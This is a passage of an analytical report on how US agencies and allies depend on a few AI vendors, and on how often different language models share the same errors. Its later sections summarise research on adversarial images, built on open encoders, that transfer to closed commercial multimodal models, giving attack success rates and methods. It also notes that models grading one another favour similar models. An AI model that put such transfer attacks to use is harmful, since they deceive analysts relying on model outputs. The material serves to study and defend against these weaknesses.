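Not all civilian agencies followed the Pentagon. The Energy Department's top technology official told FedScoop that "everybody wants" Claude, and the Federal Communications Commission signed orders for it in May and July. The dispute may therefore have increased the variety of models used across the government, with the military using several other models and some civilian offices still using Claude.

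### The NSA's access to Mythos

Although the NSA is part of the Pentagon, it was using Anthropic's Mythos Preview model after the designation. *National Security Agency is using Anthropic’s Mythos despite blacklist, Axios reports* (Hawaii Tribune-Herald, April 2026), a Reuters summary of the Axios story, cites Axios' sources as saying the model was also in wider use within the department. Reuters could not immediately confirm this. Judge Lin later cited the government's use of Mythos as a reason to doubt that its security concerns about Anthropic were sincere.

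Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that in June the Commerce Department told Anthropic to suspend access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic shut off both models for every customer to be sure of complying. Later that month, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that the restrictions had also reached the NSA, though some earlier versions may have remained usable.

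The loss seems to conflict with Anthropic's statement that it has no "kill switch", which is plausible for weights on an isolated server. The affected parts of the NSA may have used a service that Anthropic ran, which would mean the agency depended on the vendor's servers. Or officials may have switched off a local copy to obey the new limits, which would mean it depended on a policy decision by its own government.

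The June order also shows why the made-up example is optimistic in assuming independence. One letter removed two models at once because they came from the same developer. An agency that had kept Fable 5 as a backup for Mythos 5 would have lost both. A new law, court ruling or export rule could similarly affect models from several companies on the same day.

Restricted models are harder for an adversary to practise on, but few organisations have access to them, so the NSA would have fewer close substitutes if it lost one. The NSA wants access to all models, which would make such a loss easier to bear.

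### The CIA's approach to vendors

The CIA talked about avoiding dependence on particular models before the Pentagon's dispute. In an interview published by Fortune (2024), a CIA official declined to name the agency's suppliers but said "we are not tying our boat to a specific set of LLMs" (large language models), explaining that developers kept overtaking each other with each release. The agency was evaluating and using nearly all the leading models, both commercial and open source.

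By April 2026 the CIA had a second reason to want several vendors. Deputy director Michael Ellis said they would preserve its freedom of operation, and that the agency "cannot allow the whims of a single company" to limit its use of AI. Defense One noted that Ellis did not name Anthropic, but the audience would almost certainly have understood that he was referring to it.

Neither official said how many models the CIA runs on its classified networks. Trying out ten models on unclassified work is fairly easy, but each model on a top-secret network needs its own approval, so the agency may have more variety in its experiments than in the systems its analysts use for sensitive reports. Both reasons for diversifying concern performance and access, as Michael's did. With five vendors, the CIA could satisfy both and still have five models that misread the same forged letter.

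### Why agencies end up with the same systems

Officials say they want variety, but the work needed to approve a new model favours whichever product an agency has already approved. Michael said that classified networks are protective systems on which a new model takes a lot of work to install, and that this was why the Pentagon could not simply switch to other models when its dispute with Anthropic arose. Most of that work comes before the first user logs in. An office that adopts a model already running on its network avoids much of it, whereas an office that wants a different model has to justify a fresh review. Many offices can therefore end up with the same model even if each makes a sensible choice.

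Large suppliers gain from this too, because a company with its own accredited cloud can offer a new model on servers the government already trusts. A small developer with a good model has to find a host, pass the reviews and then persuade an integrator to connect it. The CIA is trying to speed up approval, which would help newcomers and might reduce concentration in the long run.

Maven is the clearest case of one system replacing many. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in March that work now done on Maven used to take "about eight or nine systems", with people moving information between them by hand. In September, the AI chief spoke of "six, eight, ten" replaced systems, according to *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (Croxton, 2026). The exact number may depend on what counts as a separate system.

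Bloomberg's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) reported that the military uses Maven in every combatant command, the headquarters that run US operations in each region of the world. The Joint Staff and parts of the intelligence community also use it. Maven had more than 20,000 users in May 2025, and CSIS estimated that it had about 80,000 a year later, based on Palantir's claim that the number doubles every six months. Palantir sells Maven, so its claim is weak evidence for the exact total, but the trend fits the Pentagon's spending plans. A March 2026 memo made Maven a programme of record, which gives it a regular place in the budget, and the Pentagon requested $2.3 billion for Maven and a related system for the 2027 financial year.

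Before Maven, staff spent 97 per cent of their time collecting data and 3 per cent analysing it, according to Drew Cukor, who founded the original project. Some consulted printouts from terminals in different places. This provided an accidental check, since someone copying a ship's position from one terminal to another might notice that the second showed something different. Users can spot such a conflict much faster on a single map if it keeps the original reports visible, but if the software merges them into one marker, users may never know the sources disagreed.

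Maven also collects much material that foreigners can influence. The US command for the Middle East connected it to 179 data sources in 2024, and the number has grown since. An adversary would have trouble deceiving all of them, but may need to deceive only one if the language model gives that source too much weight. Palantir has also shown how Maven can take in results from another company's AI system and let a language model answer questions about them, so an error from one supplier's product can reach a user through a second supplier's model.

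GenAI.mil may develop in the same direction. Andrew Mapes, a senior official in the Pentagon's AI office, told Federal News Network that the department wanted to add more models to the site and extend it from sensitive unclassified data to the classified levels IL6 and IL7. Users would then have a wider choice on classified networks, but they would reach the models through one government portal. A flaw in the portal's search tool or standing instructions could therefore affect both secret and unclassified work.

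### Section 6602

Congress has written both sharing and competition into the same law. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6602* (2025), part of the annual defence authorisation act, requires the intelligence community's chief information officer to identify commonly used AI systems that other agencies could reuse without significant changes. The list is due on 18 December 2026, a year after the act became law.

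Each agency's chief AI officer must then adopt a policy that promotes sharing these systems' code and other technical components, including "models and model weights". The policy must cover products the agency bought as well as those it built, but only as far as sharing is practical and compatible with protecting intelligence sources and methods. A vendor's licence could make sharing impractical. If the CIA paid a company to fine-tune a translation model, for example, the company might not let the CIA give the NSA a free copy.

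Sharing a model could let a small agency use one that it could never afford to develop, and let several agencies pool their testing. If one agency discovered a weakness, it could warn the others, whose copies would have it too. But an adversary who found the weakness first could use it against all of them. The legal preference for systems that need no significant modification means agencies share more weaknesses, because an agency that changes little will keep nearly all the original model's faults.

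The section also requires the chief information officer to draft model contract terms. These should reduce dependence on proprietary information, encourage competition and favour interoperable products, which work with other companies' products. Heads of agencies only have to consider the terms, whereas the chief AI officers must adopt a sharing policy. The law therefore pushes agencies somewhat more strongly towards common systems than towards several suppliers, though interoperable products would make changing supplier much easier.

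Congress also requires each agency to track its AI's performance, including efficacy, safety and trustworthiness. Because the section does not require agencies to compare errors, an agency could meet this duty by testing each system alone and might not discover that its translation model fails on the same documents as another agency's.

### Allied services

Allies buy from many of the same companies. CSIS lists NATO allies among Maven's users, and in 2025 NATO bought a version for its military command. Australia's government announced in July 2024 that AWS would build a cloud for its top-secret data. Britain's Ministry of Defence made agreements with Google Cloud and Palantir in September 2025. These purchases show more overlap in clouds and platforms than in models, because an Australian agency on AWS doesn't necessarily run the same language model as an American one.

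France uses both domestic and American suppliers. Its armed forces ministry has an agreement with the French developer Mistral, announced in January 2026, and its domestic intelligence service has used Palantir's software for years. Using a French developer reduces the risk that Washington will cut off access. It gives less protection against an adversary who wants to practise attacks, because Mistral has published the weights of many of its models.

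Israel has gone furthest towards building its own model, though it also buys from American companies. Google and Amazon provide cloud services to its government, and the Associated Press reported in February 2025 that its military used OpenAI's models through Microsoft. The following month the Guardian reported that Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence service, had been training a language model on intercepted Arabic conversations. Outsiders can't subscribe to such a model, but it may share weaknesses with public ones if its developers started from open weights. In September 2025 Microsoft disabled some cloud and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry after an inquiry into their use for surveillance.

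Common platforms matter most when allies exchange intelligence. Maven includes a tool that helps officials decide what they may release to partners and then sends the approved products to partner networks. If an American report repeats a planted falsehood, the tool could send that report to an ally. The ally may catch the falsehood if it checks the report against its own sources, but it will usually repeat the error if it only asks its own language model for a summary.

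## How often different models make the same mistakes

An ally that uses its own language model to check an American report assumes that the two models make different mistakes. Pentagon staff assume the same when they compare answers from Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok on GenAI.mil. This assumption can be wrong even when nobody is trying to deceive the models. Two models have correlated errors if they are wrong on the same inputs more often than they would be if their errors were independent. Researchers measure this by giving many models the same questions and comparing their wrong answers. Most of the questions come from public tests, so the results are only indirect evidence about intelligence work.

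### Algorithmic monoculture

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed that algorithmic monoculture, in which many decision-makers share one algorithm, can do harm even in normal conditions. In this respect it differs from a field of one crop, which does well until a disease arrives.

In the model, two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates itself or use a vendor's ranking. The vendor's ranking is more accurate but identical for both firms, whereas the firms' own rankings contain independent errors. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked person still available.

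If both firms use the vendor's list, the second firm gets the runner-up because the first has already hired the favourite. With its own list, the second firm would get its own favourite, unless the first had already hired that person. When two equally accurate lists disagree about who is best, the favourite on either list is often a better choice, on average, than the runner-up. The second firm also does better if the first chooses less accurately, because the first is then more likely to leave a good candidate behind.

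Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that when both conditions hold, a vendor can offer a ranking that is more accurate than the firms' own but leaves both firms with worse hires on average than if neither used it. Each firm still does best to use it, whatever the other does. In their proof, the vendor's ranking is just accurate enough that a firm whose rival uses it could switch back to its own ranking without loss. If the rival then switched back too, the rival would choose less accurately and leave better candidates for the first firm. The same reasoning applies with the firms reversed, so both would be better off.

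Two agencies that each have time to investigate only one suspicious ship face a similar choice. The theorem doesn't show how much they would lose by sharing a tool, and the loss may be small. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) derives a limit on the loss in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture there doesn't seem to pose a grave risk. Shared errors do more damage when an analyst uses one model to check another.

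### The chance that both models are wrong

Suppose two models answer yes-or-no questions, such as whether a ship has left port, and each is wrong on a share *p* of them. The correlation between their errors, *ρ*, is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the models fail on exactly the same questions. The chance that both are wrong is

*p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*).

The first term is the overlap expected by chance, and the second is the extra overlap from correlation. The table shows the results when each model is wrong on 10 per cent of questions.

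| Correlation | Both wrong | Models disagree | Share of agreed answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 18% | 1.2% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 9% | 6.0% |
| 1 | 10% | 0% | 10% |

An analyst who asks the first model 1,000 questions gets 100 wrong answers. If the errors are independent, the second model contradicts 90 of them, and the analyst can catch those by looking into every disagreement. At a correlation of 0.5 it contradicts only 45, and at 1 it contradicts none. Disagreements also become rarer as the correlation rises, so the models will seem more reliable even though comparing them catches fewer errors.

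A more accurate second model also helps. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula for models with different error rates:

*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁))√(*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

Two models can't both be wrong more often than the better one is wrong. If the second model is wrong on 5 per cent of questions instead of 10, and the correlation between the models' errors stays at 0.5, the chance that both are wrong falls from 5.5 to about 3.8 per cent.

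Gorbett and colleagues tested pairs drawn from 15 open-weight models in five families. They measured how often both models in a pair accepted the same false claim, using a simple classifier called a probe to read each model's judgement from its internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. The share of false claims that both models accepted changed little, falling from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent with one type of probe and rising from 8.4 to 8.9 per cent with another. Across individual pairs, that share ranged from 0.5 to 29 per cent. An agency may therefore gain little by choosing a second model only because a different company made it.

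These measurements require researchers to know the right answers, which an analyst may not learn for months, if ever. Gorbett and colleagues propose a partial check that works without the right answers. They ask each model, separately, whether 61 is larger than 72 and whether it is smaller. A model that says yes to both must be wrong about one of them, and if two models do this, they share an error. The check misses cases where both models confidently accept the false claim and reject the true one. In the experiments it caught between 5 and 78 per cent of shared errors, depending on the method and the data, so an agency could not rely on it alone.

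### Agreement on the same wrong answer

When a question has several possible answers, two models can both be wrong and still disagree, which would alert the analyst. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) therefore measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. It used 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions on Helm, a Stanford leaderboard, and 349 models' answers to 12,032 questions on a leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face.

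Each Helm question has three wrong options, so two models that both answered wrongly would pick the same option a third of the time by chance. The average pair did so 60 per cent of the time. Most Hugging Face questions have ten options, and the average pair there agreed 42 per cent of the time, against about 13 per cent by chance. Every pair on Hugging Face and 97.5 per cent of pairs on Helm agreed more often than chance would predict.

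These percentages can be combined with the formula, although they are not values of *ρ*. If both models are wrong on 5.5 per cent of questions and choose the same wrong answer in 60 per cent of those cases, the analyst sees a false agreement on 3.3 per cent of questions. If the models' errors were independent and they chose among the wrong answers at random, the figure would be about 0.3 per cent.

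Kim and colleagues then looked for features that predict agreement. On Hugging Face, having the same developer raised agreement by about 7 percentage points, and having the same basic architecture raised it by about 8. Models of similar size also agreed more. More accurate models agreed more even after the researchers accounted for these features, and two accurate models from different companies tended to make the same mistakes. On Helm, having the same developer added only about 2 points, while an increase of one standard deviation in one model's accuracy added more than 5.

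The features explained between a third and two thirds of the variation, so an agency can't predict every overlap from a list of suppliers. A Google model and a model from the company Writer chose the same wrong answer on 99.9 per cent of the questions that both got wrong. Those questions made up about a fifth of the test. The researchers knew of no public link between the two models.

They also asked 20 models to rate 1,800 pairs of résumés and job descriptions, and simulated firms that each interview their top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms chose at random, only about 0.3 per cent of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20 per cent got none. Some of these applicants were presumably unsuitable, so this is not a pure measure of error. But an agency that uses several models to sort intercepted messages has the same problem, because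 when one model ranks a message too low, the others may too.

### More capable models

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same link with accuracy using a different measure. Two very accurate models agree on most questions simply because both are right. The researchers corrected for this with a score called CAPA:

(observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

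Two models that are each right on 90 per cent of yes-or-no questions would agree on 82 per cent if their errors were independent. If they actually agree on 91 per cent, the score is 0.09/0.18, or 0.5. The full version also accounts for each model's confidence and treats different wrong answers as disagreement.

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy. They compared each model only with models from other developers in the same band, so that similarities within a company's model family would not inflate the result. Models in the more accurate bands made more similar mistakes. An agency that buys the best model from each of several companies may therefore get less variety than one that mixes strong and weak models, though the weaker models would make more mistakes.

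The researchers also had models grade one another's answers. Every grader tended to favour models similar to itself, even after the researchers accounted for the graded models' accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model marked 71 per cent of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct but only 67 per cent of those from a more accurate Llama model. An analyst who uses one model to check a summary written by a similar model may get approval too easily.

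Overlapping training data are a likely cause of shared mistakes. Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, analyse what happens when a rare case is missing from shared data. Suppose one harbour picture in 10,000 shows a certain type of landing ship. A collection of 10,000 random pictures has about a 37 per cent chance of including none. Every model trained on such a collection may then fail to recognise the ship, and retraining on the same pictures won't help. Tripling the collection reduces the chance to about 5 per cent. Retraining can help when a model failed because of random choices made during training, since those choices might differ in another run. The theory covers simple classifiers, but large language models also share much of their data, because their developers all collect text from the public internet.

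### Panels of models

If comparing two models is not enough, an agency could use a larger panel. Statisticians estimate how many independent opinions a panel of *n* members is worth with the formula

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*),

where *ρ* is the average correlation between members. As the panel grows, the result approaches 1/*ρ* and never exceeds it. With a correlation of 0.5, even a thousand models are worth fewer than two independent ones.

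*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.39 among nine models, which made the panel worth about 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would be less than one. In about half of the shared mistakes, the models labeled an item a contradiction when it was not. This could affect an analyst who uses several models to find conflicting reports.

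Analysts also estimate quantities, such as how much fuel a fleet has stored. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) compared rough numerical estimates from 15 small models. Errors had a correlation of 0.59 between models, so 30 estimates were equivalent to about 1.65 independent ones. Models from the same family were not clearly more alike than models from different families. This differs from what Kim and colleagues found, perhaps because these models were small or because estimating a number is a different task from choosing an option.

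Pairwise correlations also don't determine how often all the models in a panel fail together. If three models are each wrong half of the time, with no correlation between any two, all three could be wrong on a quarter of the questions or on none. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) measured this with 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. All 67 failed on 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2 per cent, compared with an estimate of about 2 per cent based on pairwise correlations. No method of voting or choosing among the models' answers could have got those 17 right.

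Chen compared the models on 79 graduate-level science questions, first with multiple-choice options and then without. At least one model got each question right with the options, but every model failed on ten questions without them. Guessing probably explains part of the gap, because in a large group of models at least one will usually guess correctly. Analysts seldom have a list of possible answers, so the open questions are closer to their work. The evidence is limited, however, because ten failures are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 6 to 22 per cent. A panel of language models also graded the open answers, and those models could have made the same mistakes as each other.

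*The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026), whose subject is closer to foreign-language intelligence, tested four models with yes-or-no questions about the features of 300 writing systems. All four gave the same wrong answer on 172 of 3,000 items, or 5.7 per cent. On those items, an analyst who knew little about the script would have seen four models agree and had no reason to ask a specialist.

### Forecasts of world events

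Intelligence officers often have to estimate how likely an event is. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on this task with 568 questions from Metaculus, a website where people forecast events such as elections and conflicts. The outcomes were already known at the time of the test. Spiro gave each model the question and its background and asked for a probability.

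Spiro measured each forecast's error as the predicted probability minus the outcome, which was 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A model that gave an 80 per cent chance to an event that didn't happen had an error of 0.8. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, so by the panel formula, the three forecasts were worth about 1.2 independent ones. All three models also tended to overestimate the chance that the event would happen, by between 7 and 14 percentage points on average. If an agency asked all three about the risk of an attack, they might raise the same false alarm.

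Some of the questions had probably appeared in the training data with their answers. When Spiro removed the 154 questions that all three models had answered correctly with extreme confidence, the correlation stayed about the same, at 0.78. The crowd on Metaculus was far more accurate than any of the models. On a scale where 0 is perfect and always answering 50 per cent scores 0.25, the crowd scored 0.084 and the best model, Claude, scored 0.161.

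The correlation of 0.77 probably overstates how alike the models are. The same outcome enters every model's error, so two forecasters who both gave 50 per cent for every question would have perfectly correlated errors, even if they reached that number for different reasons. Spiro compares the result with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters, but took that range from earlier research instead of measuring it on the same questions. The models are also older than the ones agencies now use and could not search for news. The finding that the models share a tendency to overestimate does not depend on the human comparison.

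Spiro also examined whether people had begun to copy the models' errors. On 179 questions that were open both before and after the launch of ChatGPT, the Metaculus crowd's forecasts moved toward the models', but no more than would be expected from forecasts gradually approaching the right answer. The test was too small to detect a modest influence. Metaculus users are also skilled forecasters, and a busy official may accept an AI forecast more readily than they would.

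### Difficult questions or similar models

Two models may fail on the same question because they are alike or because the question is hard. Suppose one report in five is difficult, and two unrelated models each independently misread half of the difficult reports and none of the easy ones. Each model is wrong on 10 per cent of all reports, and both are wrong on 5 per cent. Their errors have a correlation of 0.44 even though the models are unrelated.

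Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, re-examined the leaderboard data using a method from educational testing. The method estimates each model's ability and each question's difficulty, then predicts how often each model should be right. Once they allowed for difficulty, most of the excess agreement on Helm disappeared, and some pairs of models agreed slightly less than expected. Goel and colleagues had also checked for difficulty and found only slightly more similarity on harder questions, but their test was simpler and preliminary.

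The correction also has a weakness, because it estimates how hard each question is from the models' own mistakes. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, they seemed nearly independent of one another, because the method classed every question they all failed as hard. The similarity among OpenAI's models reappeared as the researchers added other companies' models, some of which could answer those questions. The researchers also proved that a sufficiently flexible definition of independence can explain away any pattern of agreement. Analysts therefore have to decide in advance which causes of agreement count as monoculture, and should check whether the result holds under other reasonable definitions.

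Jo and colleagues could not tell from the Helm data whether the models were independent or so similar that the data could not reveal it. But in the larger Hugging Face collection, the models formed two groups that corresponded more closely to who had developed them than to skill in particular subjects, so the researchers concluded that some monoculture was present. *Monoculture or Multiplicity*, by Gorecki and Hardt, compared 50 language models and also reached an intermediate position, finding that the models resembled each other but that changes in the wording of the prompts produced some variety.

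Two models can make the same mistakes because the reports are hard or because the models are alike, but the number of errors that get past both is the same either way. If the first model is wrong on 10 per cent of reports and the second is also wrong on half of those, both are wrong on 5 per cent of reports. The cause matters when the agency chooses a remedy. If the models share a gap in their training, a model trained on different data may help. If the report is ambiguous, a third model will probably fail as well, and the agency needs another source. A report can also be hard for every available model but easy for a person who knows the port it describes.

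### When an adversary chooses the inputs

In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) argue that monoculture is less harmful than many scholars believe. They mainly discuss hiring and consider objections about exclusion, gaming and information. Raghavan also worked on the 2021 theorem and the study of measurement, so these papers are partly one researcher's reassessment of the problem.

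The most common objection to employers sharing a hiring algorithm is that it will shut the same people out of every job. Hedden and Raghavan reply that the number of jobs is roughly fixed, so if 100 people apply for 90 jobs, ten remain unemployed whether the firms use one algorithm or many. They accept that this argument depends on scarcity, and give film awards as a case where it doesn't hold, since every jury can choose the same actor. The argument also mostly fails for intelligence, because one agency spotting a warship doesn't stop the others from spotting it, and agencies that all use the same flawed detector can all miss it.

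The reply works better for sorting messages. Analysts can't read every message, so some will stay unread under any system. But an employer who overlooks one good candidate can usually hire another, while an unread message may be the only one that mentions an attack. An adversary also has a reason to keep that message unread.

The second objection is that a single algorithm is easier to game. Hedden and Raghavan acknowledge a theoretical model in which gaming works best when everyone faces the same evaluation, but they point out that with many algorithms an applicant could concentrate on gaming one firm's. An adversary can do the same with AI models. If three models have independent errors and each misreads 10 per cent of reports, the chance that all three misread a given report is 0.1 per cent, but the chance that at least one does is 27 per cent. Using different models therefore protects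 an agency that compares their answers before acting, but it offers much less protection when separate offices each act on their own model's answer alone.

Their remedy for gaming is to combine the algorithms and use the average score, so that applicants gain more from improving their real abilities than from fooling one test. That incentive does not work on an adversary such as a navy trying to hide a landing ship from a detector, because the navy has no honest alternative that would serve its purpose.

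Hedden and Raghavan take the third objection, about information, more seriously. Several algorithms with independent errors together contain more information than one algorithm of the same quality. But firms can share an ensemble, a single system that combines the judgements of several algorithms. In simulations with 1,000 job candidates, firms that shared an ensemble made slightly better hires than firms with separate algorithms, and both did better than firms that shared one ordinary algorithm. Each firm that shared the ensemble benefited from all the information, whereas a firm with its own algorithm used only part of it.

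This argument holds for ordinary mistakes to the extent that the models' errors differ. The simulated errors were random and independent, so averaging cancelled many of them out. Errors caused by an adversary all point in the direction it wants, so averaging cancels them only if enough of the models resist the attack. Hedden and Raghavan themselves consider independent errors implausible, for people as well as algorithms. Analysts with the same training who read the same cable may also make the same mistake, so an agency should not assume that its old methods were free of correlated errors.

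The information objection is arguably most compelling when it concerns learning over time. If a shared system ranks an unfamiliar option low, nobody tries it, and the system never learns that it was good. A theorem shows that, over a long enough period, separate groups are more likely to discover the better of two options than one group that shares all its information. The theorem applies when any number of people can choose the same option, as several agencies can read the same source. If an adversary made a truthful source look unreliable early on, a shared ranking tool could hide it from every agency. A little random variation would reduce this risk, for example if each agency regularly read some low-ranked reports.

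Hedden and Raghavan also expect competition to limit the damage, because a firm can profit by finding good candidates whom its rivals overlooked. Intelligence agencies face less of this pressure because they don't compete for customers. A company usually notices within months that it has hired the wrong person, but an agency may never learn that it believed a false report. Hedden and Raghavan's point that one system is easier to examine than many still applies if the tests include the kind of material an adversary would send.

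Average error rates describe inputs that arrive by chance, but an adversary can search for inputs that cause errors. Correlated errors make that search easier. Suppose the adversary has access to only one of two models and collects reports that this model misreads. By the same formula, the expected share that will also work on the other model, which the adversary has never used, is *p* + *ρ*(1 − *p*). If each model misreads 10 per cent of reports, this share is 10 per cent when the errors are independent and 55 per cent when the correlation is 0.5.

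## Why an input that misleads one model can mislead another

The formula for correlated errors covers reports that a model misreads by accident. An adversarial example made for one model will also mislead a second if both respond similarly to small changes in the input. Two models can share many ordinary mistakes but respond differently to these changes, so correlations measured on public tests don't measure how often an attack will transfer.

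Researchers noticed transfer almost as soon as they discovered adversarial examples. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues trace the observation to a 2014 paper by Szegedy and colleagues and a 2016 paper by Papernot and colleagues. Interest grew as companies began to sell machine learning as a cloud service, because customers could then use models they couldn't inspect. For several years, researchers had evidence that transfer happened but no explanation of when it would fail.

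### Sensitivity and direction

The loss is a number that measures how wrong a model is about an input. For a picture, researchers can calculate how the loss would change if each pixel alone became slightly brighter. The list of these values is the gradient. It works like an arrow that points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and the arrow's length measures how sensitive the model is to small changes in that picture.

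An adversary who can study only a surrogate model knows the surrogate's gradient and has to hope that the target's points roughly the same way. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, showed that for a small change of size *ε* made against the surrogate,

added loss on the target ≈ *ε* × *S* × cos *θ*,

where *S* is the length of the target's gradient and *θ* is the angle between the two gradients. The cosine is 1 if the arrows point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. If they point in opposing directions it is negative, and the change makes the target more accurate. The formula treats the loss as a straight slope near the original picture. The added loss is then the distance moved times the slope in that direction, and the cosine is the share of the target's steepest slope that the surrogate's direction captures.

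Suppose *ε* is 0.2 and *S* is 5. An adversary with an exact copy of the target could add 0.2 × 5 = 1 to the target's loss. A change of the same size adds 0.8 if the adversary instead uses a surrogate whose gradient has a cosine of 0.8 with the target's (an angle of about 37 degrees), and only 0.1 if the cosine is 0.1 (about 84 degrees). If the loss must rise by 0.5 before the target mistakes a landing ship for a barge, only the first surrogate is good enough. With the second, the adversary would have to make the change five times as large, which a person would be more likely to notice. The straight-slope approximation may also be inaccurate at that size.

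Even a cosine of 0.1 is far above chance. A small colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, and two random directions in a space with that many dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.002. Random noise is therefore mostly harmless. In *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish*, Qian and Kang (2026) gave an AI shopping agent 200 choices between a cheap and an expensive product and told it to buy the cheaper one. It chose the expensive product 4 per cent of the time with normal pictures and 7 per cent of the time after they added random noise. When they instead altered the pictures to mislead the agent's own model, with the same limit on the change to each pixel, it chose the expensive product 82 per cent of the time.

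The sensitivity *S* depends only on the target, so a very sensitive model is easier to mislead with attacks built on any surrogate. Demontis and colleagues tested the theory on handwritten digits, Android malware and faces. In the digit test, the surrogate and the target learned from separate sets of 5,900 samples, and the attacker never queried the target. Simpler models of a given type had smaller gradients and resisted attacks better. Attacks transferred better when the surrogate's gradients were more closely aligned with the target's. The researchers also identified a third factor, how much a surrogate's loss changes when it learns from a different sample of the same data. If the loss changes a lot, a weak spot in the surrogate may be an accident of its training that the target doesn't share.

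The formula describes classifiers that choose between fixed labels, whereas a commercial multimodal model writes sentences. It also requires the target's gradient, which the makers of closed models keep secret. Researchers therefore can't calculate the cosine between an open-weight model's gradient and that of Claude or ChatGPT. They can only alter pictures using open models, show them to the closed model and count how often it describes them wrongly.

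### Why commercial models may line up

Two models can have matching gradients even if their parameters differ. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) considers two networks that give the same output for every input but represent the input differently inside. An altered picture is itself an input, so both networks give the same output for it. Real models never agree on everything, but models that learn similar tasks from similar data tend towards similar outputs. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues list distillation, overlapping training data, near-identical designs and shared training methods as reasons to expect this of today's foundation models.

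For pictures, the image encoder is probably the most important shared part. Many multimodal models use CLIP, an encoder trained to match pictures with their captions, or a close relative. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Malik, Naseer and Khan, 2026) found that altered pictures mislead models mainly through the encoder. The false signal is already in the encoder's output when the language model receives it.

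If so, a model that thinks longer about a misread picture shouldn't do much better, and in two studies it didn't. In *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, Yuan, Mao and colleagues (2026) misled GPT-5.4 with 44.5 per cent of their pictures in its standard mode and 46.1 per cent in its reasoning mode. For Claude Opus 4.6, the share fell from 76.8 to 74.0 per cent. In *One Attack to Fool Them All*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that the rate on GPT-5.5 rose from 64 to 70 per cent when they switched from no reasoning to high effort.

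Vendors of closed models don't publish their encoders, so their similarity to open encoders has to be inferred. For open models, Nie and colleagues compared which pictures, out of the same set of 1,000, different encoders treat as alike. CLIP encoders resembled the encoders inside two open multimodal models, LLaVA 1.6 and InternVL 3.5, particularly in the later stages of processing.

Qian and Kang altered images to mislead a reference CLIP encoder, then tested them on three other encoders. The attack succeeded 82 per cent of the time on the reference encoder, 52 per cent on EVA-CLIP, 45 per cent on SigLIP and 39 per cent on InternViT. It makes sense that EVA-CLIP had the highest rate of the three, because it is the most closely related to CLIP. Qian and Kang call the comparison preliminary, but it suggests that the attack can still work on a different encoder, with its success rate reduced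 by roughly a third to a half.

### Tests on closed commercial models

Yuan, Nie and their colleagues used nearly the same test, as did Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026) in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*. Each team took 1,000 photographs and paired each with an unrelated one. They used only open encoders to alter the first photograph slightly, so that a model would describe it as if it were the second. No pixel could change by more than 16 of its 255 brightness steps, or about 6 per cent. A closed model then described both the altered photograph and the second one, and GPT-4o scored the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1. A score of about 0.5 or more counted as success.

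Jia and colleagues ran this test in August 2026 on the most recent commercial models in any of these studies. They compared three attack methods, including their own, which was the newest.

| Model | Success of the weakest method | Success of the strongest method |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 24.5% | 55.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29.6% | 59.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 31.5% | 61.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.9% | 75.6% |
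| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 55.3% | 81.2% |

With 1,000 pairs per model, chance could shift each model's result by only about 3 percentage points either way, and the differences between vendors are larger than that. The three GPT models were the most resistant under every method, but no public information explains why. Their encoder may be less like the open encoders, or OpenAI may process pictures differently before they reach the model.

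Nie and colleagues tested altered pictures on ten commercial models and misled them with 77.1 per cent of the pictures on average. Grok 4.3, from the model family that the Pentagon now uses on Maven, gave the wrong description for 85.7 per cent. The researchers also asked six commercial models specific questions about pictures, which is closer to an analyst's work than asking for a general description. Average accuracy fell from 60.7 per cent on the original pictures to 16.1 per cent on the altered ones.

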